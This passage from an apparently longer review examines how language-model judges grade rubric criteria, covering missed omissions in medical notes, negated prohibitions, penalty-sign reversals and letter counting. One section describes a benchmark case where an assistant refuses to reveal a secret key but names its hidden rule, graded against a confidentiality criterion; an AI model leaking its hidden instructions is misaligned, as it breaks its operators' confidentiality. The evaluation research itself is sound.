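This comparison probably exaggerates how much harder omissions are to find than insertions. A line about Harry Potter stands out in an old poem or a piece of code, and the models were told in the prompt that the extra lines were about Harry Potter. They could therefore find those lines without looking at the original. Inserting lines from a similar poem would have forced the models to compare the two versions, as they had to do for omissions.

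### Whether attention explains the failure

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism through which a transformer (the design behind most language models) draws on its input. Their argument has four steps, the last of which they leave implicit:

1. Attention retrieves information by matching a query against a key for each token in the input.
2. A deleted line has no tokens in the edited copy, so it has no keys there.
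3. A model therefore cannot attend to the gap.
4. A model has to attend to the gap to notice the omission.

The first three steps follow from how attention works. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that a query q gives to token j is

weight on token j = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ)

where kⱼ is the key of token j and the sum runs over all the tokens that the model can attend to from that position. The weights add up to 1, and all of the weight goes to tokens that exist.

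The fourth step is doubtful. The deleted line is still in the original, where it has tokens and keys like any other line. A model could search the copy for each line of the original and detect the omission when it finds no match, without attending to a gap. It could also detect that two neighbouring lines in the copy are not neighbours in the original.

The scores are also evidence against the fourth step. A deleted number leaves no more trace than a deleted line of code, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning scored 91.4% on number sequences and 35.7% on code changes. Length does not explain the difference, since the original number sequences average about 1,500 tokens and the original code about 1,700. So the lack of a key cannot be enough to make an omission undetectable.

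To test their explanation, Fu and colleagues marked each gap with either a "missing line" tag or a row of underscores. This raised F1 by an average of 35.7%, or about 16 percentage points, over three models and both markers. The gain fits the attention explanation, because the gap now has a token. But the markers also show where lines are missing and how many, which turns the task into a presence check where the model only has to find the markers and copy the corresponding lines from the original. They would therefore also help a model that loses its place when comparing long texts.

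Marking the gaps also leaves most of the difficulty in place. On poems and code changes, the better marker raised the average from 38.8% to 59.5%, little more than a third of the way to the 95.6% for insertions. Fu and colleagues ran the models through commercial interfaces and measured their answers, not their attention. They call their explanation an initial hypothesis, and the evidence supports their cautious conclusion that the lack of anything to attend to is at least one aspect of the problem.

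### Doctors' notes with one fact removed

A judge rarely has a complete version of the response to compare against. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges in this harder situation, using notes of medical consultations. The judge reads the consultation transcript and the note, and flags the note if it has problems. Some doctors use AI scribes, which draft the note from a recording. In three published audits cited by Fox and colleagues, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of errors in scribes' notes.

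To test a judge, the researchers needed notes with exactly one known gap. Notes written by clinicians could not serve as the complete version. When a model audited 98 of them against their transcripts by a strict standard, it found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Fox and colleagues therefore built each answer key from the transcript:

1. A model listed the facts that the transcript establishes, without seeing any note.
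2. Three further model calls checked the list for unsupported, trivial and missing facts.
3. A model repaired the clinician's note to agree with the transcript and the list, which produced the clean note.
4. The researchers made a flawed copy of the clean note with a single error.

They tested the first step on consultations they had written themselves and for which they already had lists of facts. It recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the 27 lists that passed the checks.

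The benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, of which 495 are for evaluation. The flawed copy lacks a fact in 293 of these and contains an added or altered statement in the other 202. Removing a fact was harder than expected because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every mention, 55 failed the researchers' checks, often because a mention survived or the note no longer read naturally. The omission pairs therefore differ in how much of the fact remains. The flawed copy has no trace of it in 150 pairs, a fragment in 86, and a full restatement elsewhere in the note in 57.

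Fox and colleagues scored judges in two ways. Paired discrimination measures how often a judge rates the flawed note below its clean twin, with ties counting half:

paired discrimination = (pairs ordered correctly + ½ × ties) / all pairs

A judge that orders 43% of pairs correctly and ties on 41% scores about 0.63, compared with 0.50 for guessing. In real use, the judge has no clean version of the same note for comparison, so the researchers also measured how often it flagged notes with an omission (its detection rate) and how often it flagged clean notes (its false-alarm rate). A judge gives a false pass when it misses an omission and a false fail when it flags a clean note.

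The first experiment tested eight simple judge designs on one GPT-family model, which answered without reasoning first. "Support" means the judge checks whether the transcript supports what the note contains, and "completeness" means it also checks whether anything important is missing.

| Judge checks | Answer | Calls | Paired, added or altered content | Paired, omissions | Detection, omissions | False alarms |
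|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
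| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight designs were good at spotting added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94) and poor at spotting omissions (0.50 to 0.63). But four of them were not told to look for omissions, so their low scores do not show that they could not find them. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) found that narrow instructions can make models leave out things they would otherwise report. GPT-4o mentioned a second, dangerous finding in 8% of 64 scenarios when asked for a detailed work-up of a lung nodule, and in nearly all of them when asked for all significant findings.

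The four designs that also checked completeness are a fairer test, but they did only slightly better. Their balanced accuracy on omissions, calculated from the last two columns, ranges from 49.5% to 55.1%. The two yes/no versions flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about a third of the clean ones.

Fox and colleagues also gave two of the eight prompts to a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found the same asymmetry. It scored 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, against 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content. With the better prompt it detected about 20% of omissions with at most 3.6% false alarms, so detection is not always near chance. But Gemini could not run without reasoning, so the comparison does not show whether the model or the reasoning made the difference.

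### Rewording, voting and prompt search

The eight designs show how much the usual adjustments help. Each row below averages four comparisons in which only one choice changed.

| Change | Average gain in paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| Also ask about completeness | 0.052 |
| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | 0.053 |
| Combine eight calls instead of making one | 0.036 |

Asking about completeness made the judge catch more omissions but also raise more false alarms, and asking for a score reduced both. Neither change made the judge much better at telling notes with omissions from notes without them. Voting helped least, as one would expect if most of the errors are consistent rather than random.

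Wording had a clearer effect in one case, a judge that the researchers' company already used in production. Its prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line did not help, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, from 13.1% with the line deleted, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. The judge still missed about three quarters of the omissions, and its paired discrimination was only 0.556.

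Fox and colleagues also tried GEPA, a method for improving prompts automatically. It runs a prompt on training examples, has a language model read descriptions of the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps rewrites that score better. In the main test, the best rewritten prompt for checking individual facts gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original on 47 unseen consultations. The best rewritten prompt for judging whole notes gained 0.4 points on the unseen consultations, far less than the variation between repeated runs of the original prompt.

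In these searches, the judge had to answer without reasoning. An earlier GEPA search had produced a prompt that told the judge to mentally list the important facts in the transcript and then check the note for each. Without reasoning, the judge had little room to follow this instruction, and it flagged 23.0% of notes with omissions and 21.9% of clean ones. When Fox and colleagues later ran the same prompt with reasoning, it was one of their two methods that worked. The failure of prompt search therefore applies only to judges that answer immediately, because no one ran a new search with reasoning switched on.

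### Listing the facts, then checking them

The method that worked better asks the judge about specific facts instead of asking "Is anything missing?" Suppose a patient says during the consultation that she is allergic to clindamycin, an antibiotic, and the note leaves this out. A judge that checks only for unsupported statements won't catch the omission. But if the allergy is on a list of facts to check, the judge can look for it in the note and find that it's missing.

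Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this in separate calls:

1. One model reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so gaps in the note cannot influence the list.
2. A second call removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It doesn't see the grades, which might affect how hard it looks.
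4. Another call looks again for the facts marked absent. It can overturn a verdict only by quoting the note, and a program confirms that the quotation is really there.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

This method detected 24.6% of notes with omissions (72 of 293) and flagged 2.7% of clean ones (3 of 112). Each flag includes the missing fact, so a doctor can check it.

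The last step matters because averaging the verdicts would hide the omission. A note that contains 37 of 38 facts still has 97% coverage. In the 47 consultations kept for the final test, coverage averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. A threshold on coverage detected 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Flagging any absent critical fact detected 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same verdicts. Fox and colleagues devised this rule after seeing the results for those consultations, but it did at least as well on the omission pairs they had not used to devise it (27.8%).

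The other working method is the prompt from the early GEPA search, run with reasoning. It asks for a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs. This detected 36.9% of omissions (108 of 293) with 6.2% false alarms (7 of 112), at roughly a tenth of the pipeline's measured cost per note. The threshold works only if the judge gives nearly all clean notes a perfect score, so users would have to check that this holds for their own notes.

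The pipeline reaches a balanced accuracy of about 61% and the single prompt about 65%. Both are clearly better than the simple designs, but they still miss most omissions. Unlike the single prompt, the pipeline is also worse at spotting false statements, because adding an invented symptom to a note does not remove any fact on the list. Anyone who uses the pipeline would need another judge for invented content.

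### Where the gain comes from

The pipeline differs from a simple judge in that it has a list of facts, gives a separate verdict on each, and uses more computation. To separate these effects, Fox and colleagues tested intermediate versions on the same 131 omission pairs. The last row uses a version of the pipeline that needs less computation because it skips the grading and only marks each fact as present or absent.

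| Judge | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole note | 0.570 |
| One score, with the list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 |
| One score, with reasoning | 0.670 |
| One score, with the list and reasoning | 0.699 |
| A separate verdict on each listed fact, without reasoning | 0.786 |

Adding the list accounts for 0.064 of the total 0.216 gain, about 30%. The rest appears only when the judge must give a verdict on every fact. The exact split is uncertain because the version with the list ran only once and the two lists were not identical. But even a judge with both the list and reasoning did worse than one that gave separate verdicts without reasoning.

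The questions also have to be about specific facts. G-Eval, which scores several general qualities separately, reached 0.568 on omissions in the full evaluation set. A judge that worked through a checklist of about 25 items drawn from the transcript reached 0.647, and a method that checked about 62 facts reached 0.817. Splitting an open question into other open questions still leaves the judge to work out what the response should include.

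The best evidence for list-then-check comes from the separate verdicts. Fox and colleagues argue that their two methods arrived at this solution independently, which would strengthen the case for it, but the evidence from the single prompt is weaker than this suggests. With reasoning, the single prompt scored 0.669 on paired discrimination and the ordinary completeness prompt scored 0.670, so telling the judge to list facts first did not help it order the pairs. The single prompt's advantage was that it gave nearly all clean notes a perfect score, but the researchers did not test whether the ordinary prompt would also do so with reasoning.

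### When the fact survives elsewhere

Both methods fail when the main statement of a fact is missing but a restatement remains elsewhere in the note. For example, the examination section might omit a finding that the doctor's conclusions still cite. Of the 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged 4 (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate on clean notes.

Whether these are errors is debatable, because the note still contains the fact. Under the cheaper pipeline's instructions, a fact counts as captured if it appears in an unexpected section, and under the single prompt, the judge should not penalise a note for recording a fact only once. A judge that passes these notes is therefore following its instructions. Without the 57 pairs, detection rises to 30.5% for the pipeline and 44.1% for the single prompt.

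Fox and colleagues reply that a fact in the wrong place can still cause harm. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full benchmark, the surviving statement was under a different heading, where a reader who checked only the relevant section would miss it. They suggest checking each section separately but did not test this. Rubric writers can solve this by stating the requirement precisely, because these notes meet the criterion "the note records the finding" but not "the examination section records the finding."

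### Reasons for caution

All 202 pairs with added or altered content came from an earlier round of construction, while 185 of the 293 omission pairs were built later and by different methods. If the earlier errors were unusually easy to spot, this would exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of error. But using only the new omission pairs widened the gap for the best simple design from 0.305 to 0.329. The same design also did well on MEDEC, a separate set of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. These checks make it unlikely that the construction rounds explain the whole difference, although the researchers had no newly built set of added or altered content to compare.

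A more serious concern is that the pipeline resembles the way the researchers built the benchmark. Both begin by listing facts from the transcript, so the pipeline may be good at finding the facts that the researchers chose to remove. Fox and colleagues point out that another method with different prompts did equally well, but that method also lists facts from the transcript, so its success shows only that the exact wording of the prompts doesn't matter.

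Real notes are a better test because nobody planted the omissions in them. Fox and colleagues ran three judges on 261 notes from commercial scribes. A panel had confirmed an omission in 87 of the notes and found no errors in the other 174.

| Judge | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple design | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, original threshold | 85.1% | 44.2% |
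| Single prompt, new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% |

The simple judge did much better here than on the constructed notes, where it detected only 8.3% of omissions, possibly because real notes often have several faults and a judge can flag a note with an omission for a different fault. The single prompt with a new threshold detected slightly more omissions than the simple judge and raised about half as many false alarms. This improvement is useful but much smaller than the one on the constructed notes. The measured false-alarm rates may be too high, because the panel could have missed errors in the notes it cleared.

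The human checks are limited too. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed and, without knowing which had given which verdict, sided with the pipeline every time. But the physician had co-written the paper and designed the materials. An outside clinician checked the severity scale, but nobody outside the team checked the judges' verdicts.

The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. They did the study at Composo, where the lead author works, and they declare that they build evaluation tools commercially and designed the pipeline themselves. A finding that simple judges fail and structured ones do better could help sell such tools. But they published the benchmark, the prompts and most of the verdicts, and some of the results are unflattering to them. Their production judge scored 0.518 on omissions, close to chance, and a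 single prompt detected more omissions than their pipeline at a fraction of the cost.

### Human reviewers and related studies

People do not seem to share this particular weakness. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained deliberate errors. They missed most of the errors, catching about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. This is only indirect evidence about clinical notes, since the task was different and no one has tested physicians on the pairs the judges saw.

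Other research on judges is mostly consistent with the findings of Fox and colleagues. They cite a concurrent study by DeLucia and colleagues (2026), in which judges of medical completeness also performed at or slightly above chance. Better prompts mainly changed how readily those judges flagged a problem. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that one related result on clinical text supports the opposite conclusion.

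Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a similar asymmetry outside medicine. They planted errors in lists of correct answers and asked models to review them. The models noticed wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Their detection rate exceeded their false-alarm rate on correct lists by 30 percentage points for wrong inclusions and 9 for omissions, and the omissions figure was not clearly above zero.

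List-then-check can find only the omissions that are on its list, and other results from Chen and colleagues suggest that the list itself may be incomplete. They gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". Models of different sizes had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.77 when they judged words one at a time, but only 0.26 to 0.48 when they wrote out all the words that fit. These models answered without reasoning, and for GPT-5.1, reasoning closed almost all of the gap. Still, a judge that has to produce a complete list may leave something out for the same reason the response did.

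This risk depends on where the list comes from. In the clinical study, the model extracted facts from a transcript and recovered nearly all of those that human authors had listed. That result does not show that a list will be complete when the judge has no such source, such as when it grades "leaves out no step of the refund policy" without seeing the policy.

### Why this says little about prohibitions

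Judges may still be able to grade "does not mention a competitor" despite these results, because that criterion names what to look for. The clinical study shows how much naming it matters. When the cheaper pipeline checked named facts, it scored 0.935 in one run on pairs in which every trace of the fact was gone.

A response that breaks a prohibition also contains the evidence, so detecting the violation is closer to spotting added content, which the judges in the clinical study did well. The nearest test of a prohibition in these studies is the insertion experiment by Fu and colleagues, who in effect asked models to find every line about Harry Potter. The three models scored at least 99.4% on poems and between 86.2% and 97.1% on code changes. But the lines were conspicuous, and because every document contained some, the experiment does not show how often a model would report a forbidden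 mention in a text that has none.

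## Prohibitions, negative wording and penalty criteria

To grade a prohibition correctly, a judge has to understand what the criterion forbids, find any banned item in the response, and report the finding in the form the scoring formula expects. An error at any of these steps can produce the same wrong verdict.

Suppose the reply about the kettle names Brightway, a competitor, and the criterion is "does not mention a competitor". One judge misses the name and passes the reply. A second judge detects the name but misreads the criterion as requiring a mention, and also passes the reply. Now suppose the criterion is instead a penalty, "mentions a competitor", worth −3 points. A third judge detects the name and identifies it as a fault, but answers "unmet" because the reply did something wrong. In all three cases, the reply loses no points.

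A reply that names no competitor helps tell the three errors apart. A judge that searches poorly still grades it correctly. A judge that misreads the negation fails it for not mentioning a competitor, and a judge that confuses the sign answers "met", which deducts three points from a reply without the fault. Balanced accuracy is therefore 50% for a judge that overlooks every violation, but zero for one that consistently misreads the negation or reverses the sign. Balanced accuracy well below 50% on such criteria suggests that the judge's problem isn't poor search.

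### When approval replaces the check

In the hidden-rule case from Peng and colleagues, an assistant rightly refused to reveal a secret key but cited the rule it had been told not to mention. The judge still passed the response on the criterion against quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions.

The judge could hardly have overlooked the assistant's mention of the rule, because in the condensed version that Peng and colleagues print, the reply is a single sentence that names the rule in capital letters. The judge gave as its reason that the assistant had refused to reveal secrets, which is true of the key but doesn't address the instructions.

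The judge may have approved of the response as a whole instead of checking it against the criterion. The refusal is the most important thing the assistant did, and it was right. Because the criterion also concerns confidentiality, approving of the refusal can seem to settle it. The violation is also easy to excuse because it occurs in the same sentence as the refusal. The judge may instead have confused the two hidden rules, or decided that naming a rule is not the same as paraphrasing it. A judge's written reason does not reliably show how it reached its verdict, so a single case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

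In another case, a criterion required a coding assistant to read a file before editing it. The assistant created a file and then edited it without reading it first. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the criterion as met because the assistant already had the file's contents, but the human label was unmet. The judge had graded the rule's apparent purpose instead of the rule itself. Many programmers would agree that rereading the file was pointless, but then the criterion needs an exception for new files.

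The guidelines for human annotators forbid marking a criterion as satisfied solely because the behaviour appears reasonable. Peng and colleagues do not report how often judges make this mistake, but the judges' scores on coding rules give an upper limit. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest balanced accuracy on these rules, 89.0%. Even if it correctly passed every rule the assistant followed, it must have caught at least 78% of the broken ones, because the average of 100% and 78% is 89%. It can therefore have made this mistake on at most 22% of broken rules. With Llama 3.1 8B excluded as before, the median judge scored 76.4%, which gives a limit of about 47%. The true shares are probably much lower, since judges also miss violations for other reasons and wrongly fail some rules that the assistant followed. The category also includes positive rules, such as a required style of communication.

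Peng and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that allowed a pass only when the assistant explicitly and completely satisfied the criterion. Of the six judges tested, three improved and three got worse. The overall score rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and by 8.5 for gpt-oss-120b, but fell by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6. The test used only a fifth of the coding criteria, about 170, so a few verdicts could move these scores considerably. The wording also suits prohibitions poorly, because a response obeys a ban by leaving something out, and it is unclear how it could do that explicitly.

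### Whether judges misread "not"

Early language models handled negation badly. Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, asked models such as BERT to fill in the missing word in pairs of sentences like "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …". The models tended to complete both with the same word, such as "fly". These models were much smaller than current judges and had no training in following instructions. Filling in a missing word is also a different task from checking a response against a criterion, so the result is a reason to test judges on negation but not evidence that they fail.

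The accuracies that Pan and colleagues measured on content exclusion suggest that judges do not usually ignore the word "not". A judge that ignored it in every ban would reverse its verdicts and score close to zero, but the four judges scored between 71.4% and 87.8%. If misread negations caused every error, GPT-4o would have misread about 29% of these criteria and gpt-oss-120b about 12%. Some errors must come from failed searches and wrong labels, so the real shares should be lower. These upper limits are rough because language models also supplied the gold labels, and a misreading they shared with the judge would not count as an error.

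Negation can also occur in the response. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a legal benchmark. In one of its exam questions, Qian receives another person's parcel by mistake and refuses to return the flying disc inside. One penalty criterion deducts five points if the answer identifies this refusal as fraud. The reference answer contains the sentence "I do not agree that Qian commits fraud" and discusses the refusal at length. It has all the important words of the penalty criterion, so a judge that missed the "not" would deduct points from a correct answer.

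A positive criterion can also contain a prohibition. In another example from *LEXRUBRIC*, a criterion awards seven points for clearly concluding that two men did not commit a certain trademark crime, and it excludes conditional conclusions. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, marked the criterion as met. But in its explanation for a different criterion, it described the answer's conclusion as "usually they do not constitute this crime unless supplementary evidence proves" that they took part. That sounds like a conditional conclusion, and the judge's explanation for the pass doesn't mention the exclusion. Chen and colleagues present this as sample output without a human label, so the pass may or may not be an error. A rubric writer could avoid the problem by making the exclusion a separate criterion, so that the judge has to give a verdict on it.

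### How a penalty criterion can reverse a score

A penalty criterion describes a fault, so "met" means the response has that fault. Suppose a rubric for medical answers includes "fails to state the dose", worth −5 points. Here "good" and "bad" refer only to whether the response states the dose.

| Response | Verdict | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: states the dose | Unmet | 0 | Correct |
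| Good: states the dose | Met | −5 | False pass, which wrongly deducts points |
| Bad: omits the dose | Met | −5 | Correct |
| Bad: omits the dose | Unmet | 0 | False fail, which lets the fault go unpunished |

If meeting a criterion subtracts five points, a judge that instead answers the question "Is the response good?" will mark the criterion "met" for a good response and "unmet" for a bad one. The good response then loses five points and the bad one loses none. Suppose the positive criteria are worth 20 points and both responses earn 15 of them. HealthBench's scoring convention, which Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, divides a response's total by the available positive points. The good response should score 75% and the bad one 50%, but the judge's error swaps the two scores.

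If a judge reverses only a fraction f of its verdicts, the good response loses 5f points on average and the bad one loses 5(1 − f). The good response's average advantage is therefore

5(1 − f) − 5f = 5(1 − 2f)

With 10% of verdicts reversed, the advantage shrinks from five points to four. At 50% it disappears, and above 50% the criterion rewards the fault. A failed search cannot cause the criterion to reward the fault on its own, because a judge that never notices a fault treats good and bad responses alike.

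The table also shows that a false pass is lenient on an ordinary criterion but harsh on a penalty criterion, and that the reverse holds for a false fail. A study that combines false passes on both kinds of criterion could report a judge as neither lenient nor strict even if the judge always favours the response.

Penalty criteria also differ in what the judge has to find. If a response commits the fault in "Identifies the refusal as fraud", the judge can point to the passage that does so. No single passage can show that a response "Fails to state the dose", so the judge must read the whole response to establish that no dose appears. Some penalties require both kinds of check. One in *LEXRUBRIC* deducts eight points if an answer assumes, without questioning it or giving counterarguments, that two people had agreed on a loan. The judge has to find the assumption and then search the rest of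 the answer for any challenge to it.

### What grading prompts do to prevent this

Grading prompts often include instructions to prevent sign reversal. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with rubrics, includes a prompt in the style of HealthBench. The prompt warns the judge that a criterion may describe something undesirable and carry negative points, and tells it to report whether the criterion is met, "not whether the response is good or not". In one example, a user asks whether smoking is good for them, the assistant says that it is bad, and the criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information". The correct verdict is false because the answer was accurate. The verdict is also false in a second example, where the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the response is concise.

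The prompt also requires an explanation before the verdict, which makes sign errors easier to diagnose. If a judge writes that the response gives the dose and then marks "fails to state the dose" as met, it found the right evidence but reported the wrong verdict. If it writes that the response gives no dose when the response does give one, it missed the evidence.

The prompt in *LEXRUBRIC* has a longer section on negative criteria. It tells the judge that a penalty criterion may mention what a good answer would contain, but that the judge should check only whether the fault is present. It also describes a fault as "triggered", a more natural word than "met" for something undesirable. The last line of the section states whether the current criterion is negative, so the judge doesn't have to infer this from the wording. However, that line may also draw the judge's attention to whether the answer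 is good, which it is supposed to ignore. Neither paper tests its prompt without these instructions, so neither shows how many errors they prevent.

Other instructions in the same prompts can have unintended effects on penalties. Under the *LEXRUBRIC* prompt, the judge must answer "false" if matching the answer to the criterion would take several steps of inference or too much interpretation. This makes grading strict on positive criteria, where a doubtful answer earns no points, but lenient on penalty criteria, where it loses none. Both prompts also allow "true" only if the response meets every part of a criterion. If a penalty reads "gives the wrong dose and omits the warning", a response with only one of these faults escapes the deduction.

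The wording of the criterion can add to the confusion. In *RubricHub*, the prompt for writing penalties requires each one to begin with a phrase such as "Penalize if", as in "Penalize if any explicit constraint from the question is ignored or contradicted." This tells the grader what to do instead of describing the response. If the judge receives this wording unchanged, "met" could mean either that the response broke a constraint or that it respected them all. "Ignores or contradicts an explicit constraint" would be clearer.

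The scoring formula can apply a criterion's sign, so the judge does not need it. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of rubric-based training, takes this approach. The judge returns a verdict z, which is 1 if the criterion is met and 0 if it is not. To record whether the response did what the rubric wanted, the formula uses z for criteria with positive weights and 1 − z for those with negative weights. The formula cannot make a sign error, but it still relies on the judge to report whether the described fault is present, not whether the response is good.

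### Error rates on penalty criteria

Li and colleagues say that penalties led to worse training results because their grader had low accuracy on negative criteria. They do not report an error rate, but cite the original HealthBench paper (Arora and colleagues, 2025). Plesner and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that leading models can match the agreement between human graders on some tasks. These claims can both be true, because a grader can agree well with humans overall and still have a high error rate on a small group of criteria.

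Plesner and colleagues also had two experts in rubric data review Claude Opus 4.6's grades on 50 HealthBench criteria, and neither found an error. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about penalties in particular. If ten of the 50 were penalty criteria, for example, a judge with a true error rate of 26% on penalties would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all ten right.

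The human check in *LEXRUBRIC* is larger but has a similar limitation. Three legal experts graded six models' answers to 50 questions, and the judge agreed with them on 79.36% of verdicts on average. Chen and colleagues do not report agreement separately for positive and negative criteria. If a tenth of the criteria were penalties, a judge could get every penalty wrong and everything else right, and still agree with the experts on 90% of verdicts. The overall figure therefore cannot show whether the long instructions on negative criteria worked.

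Li and colleagues compared graders of different sizes with human judgments on 940 criteria. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.58 for a model with 7 billion parameters to 0.74 for one with 30 billion. Models larger than that did about as well or slightly better. The results suggest that a very small judge is a poor choice for any rubric. They do not separate criteria that add points from those that subtract them either, so they do not show whether larger judges handle penalties well.

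### Rewriting criteria positively

Rubric writers can try to avoid these problems by rewriting negative criteria as positive ones, which can mean removing the negative points, the negative wording, or both. Changing "fails to state the dose", worth −5 points, to "states the dose", worth 5 points, removes both. But replacing a penalty for "mentions a competitor" with a reward for "does not mention a competitor" removes the negative points and adds a negation, so the new criterion may be easier to score but harder to read.

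A rewrite preserves the meaning if, for every possible response, exactly one of the two versions is true. "States the dose" and "fails to state the dose" pass this test. "Discusses only the shop's own products" is not a faithful replacement for "does not mention a competitor", because a reply that discusses only the courier fails the first criterion but meets the second.

Replacing a penalty for an error with a reward for the correct answer usually changes the grading too, because a response may not address the point at all. In the exam question about the flying disc, the rubric awards seven points for clearly disagreeing that Qian committed fraud and deducts five for identifying his refusal as fraud. An answer that takes no position gets zero on both, so the two criteria distinguish correct, silent and wrong answers. If the rubric writer replaced the penalty with a second reward for disagreeing,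 silent and wrong answers would get the same score.

Rewriting a penalty criterion as a requirement can change verdicts on borderline responses, even when the two are exact logical opposites. Suppose an answer says to take "the usual amount", and the judge counts doubtful matches as unmet. The answer loses no points under the penalty "fails to state the dose", as if it had stated the dose, but if the criterion is rewritten as "states the dose", it earns no points, as if it had omitted the dose. The rewrite therefore makes the rubric stricter.

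Rewriting also changes the scale of the score. In the earlier example with 20 positive points, the good and bad responses scored 75% and 50%. If stating the dose earns five points instead, there are 25 positive points, and the scores become 20/25 and 15/25, or 80% and 60%. The order is the same, but the gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 20. Rewriting a prohibition also gives points for doing nothing. If the five points were for not mentioning a competitor, an empty reply would score 20%.

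In an experiment that is sometimes relevant to this advice, Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, once with only positive criteria and once with penalties added. The model trained without penalties scored 66.2 on HealthBench, against 63.2 for the model trained with them, and 75.3 against 74.2 on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark. (The paper's tables give 79.5 instead of 75.3 for what appears to be the same model.) Because the experiment removed the penalties instead of rewording them, it does not show that positive wording makes a judge more accurate.

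It also does not establish that grading errors caused the difference. The prompt for writing penalties calls for a penalty for every explicit instruction in the question, and the prompt for writing positive criteria also calls for full coverage of those instructions. A model that ignored an instruction could therefore lose the reward and receive a penalty for the same fault. Removing the penalties would end this double counting even if the judge had graded them perfectly.

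To measure the effect of wording, researchers would need to grade the same responses with both versions of each criterion and compare the verdicts with the same human labels, reversed for one version. The two versions would have to be exact opposites, since otherwise a change in accuracy could come from a change in meaning. None of the papers on penalty criteria discussed here reports such a test. A rubric writer can still avoid the known risks by describing the fault in plain affirmative words, such as "mentions a competitor", and letting the scoring formula subtract the points.

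## Counts and formats

A language model can summarise a text accurately and still miscount the items in it, because missing one item makes a count wrong but rarely makes a summary inaccurate. Researchers have proposed that the model reads tokens instead of letters and words, loses the running total over a long text, or estimates the number without counting. Each of these explains some errors. A judge can also differ from the gold label because it and the annotators disagree about what to count, in which case the criterion needs to be fixed rather than the judge.

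### Two sentences without the letter "e"

Checking the letter-ban example from Lee and colleagues requires an easy count of sentences and a hard search for the letter "e". Human annotators judged that the response "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree" met the two-sentence requirement but broke the ban on "e".

The judge can count the sentences easily because the tokens contain all the information it needs. Each sentence begins with a capital letter and ends with a full stop, which usually has its own token. The text has no abbreviations or headings that could obscure where a sentence ends, and it has only two sentences.

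The letter ban is harder. The response has 46 letters in 13 words, and four of the letters are "e": one in "near", one in "lone" and two in "tree". A language model receives each token as a number, and a short, common word such as "tree" is usually a single token whose number doesn't encode its spelling. The model has to rely on what it learned about spelling during training. The judge can fail this response by recalling the spelling of only one of the three words, but to pass a response that obeys the ban, it has to be right about every word.

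Lee and colleagues also use a paraphrase of the response that changes the first sentence to "Sunlight shimmers on a tranquil pond." The word "shimmers" adds a fifth "e", but the correct verdict is still a fail because the response had already broken the ban. A judge that checked only the first sentence would wrongly pass the original but could correctly fail the paraphrase.

Tokens are probably not the only reason models miscount, even when they count letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) examines how open models count characters. A model processes text in a series of layers. In these models, the early layers encoded the character count but the final layers suppressed it, so the models answered incorrectly despite having information about the letters.

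### Running totals and estimates

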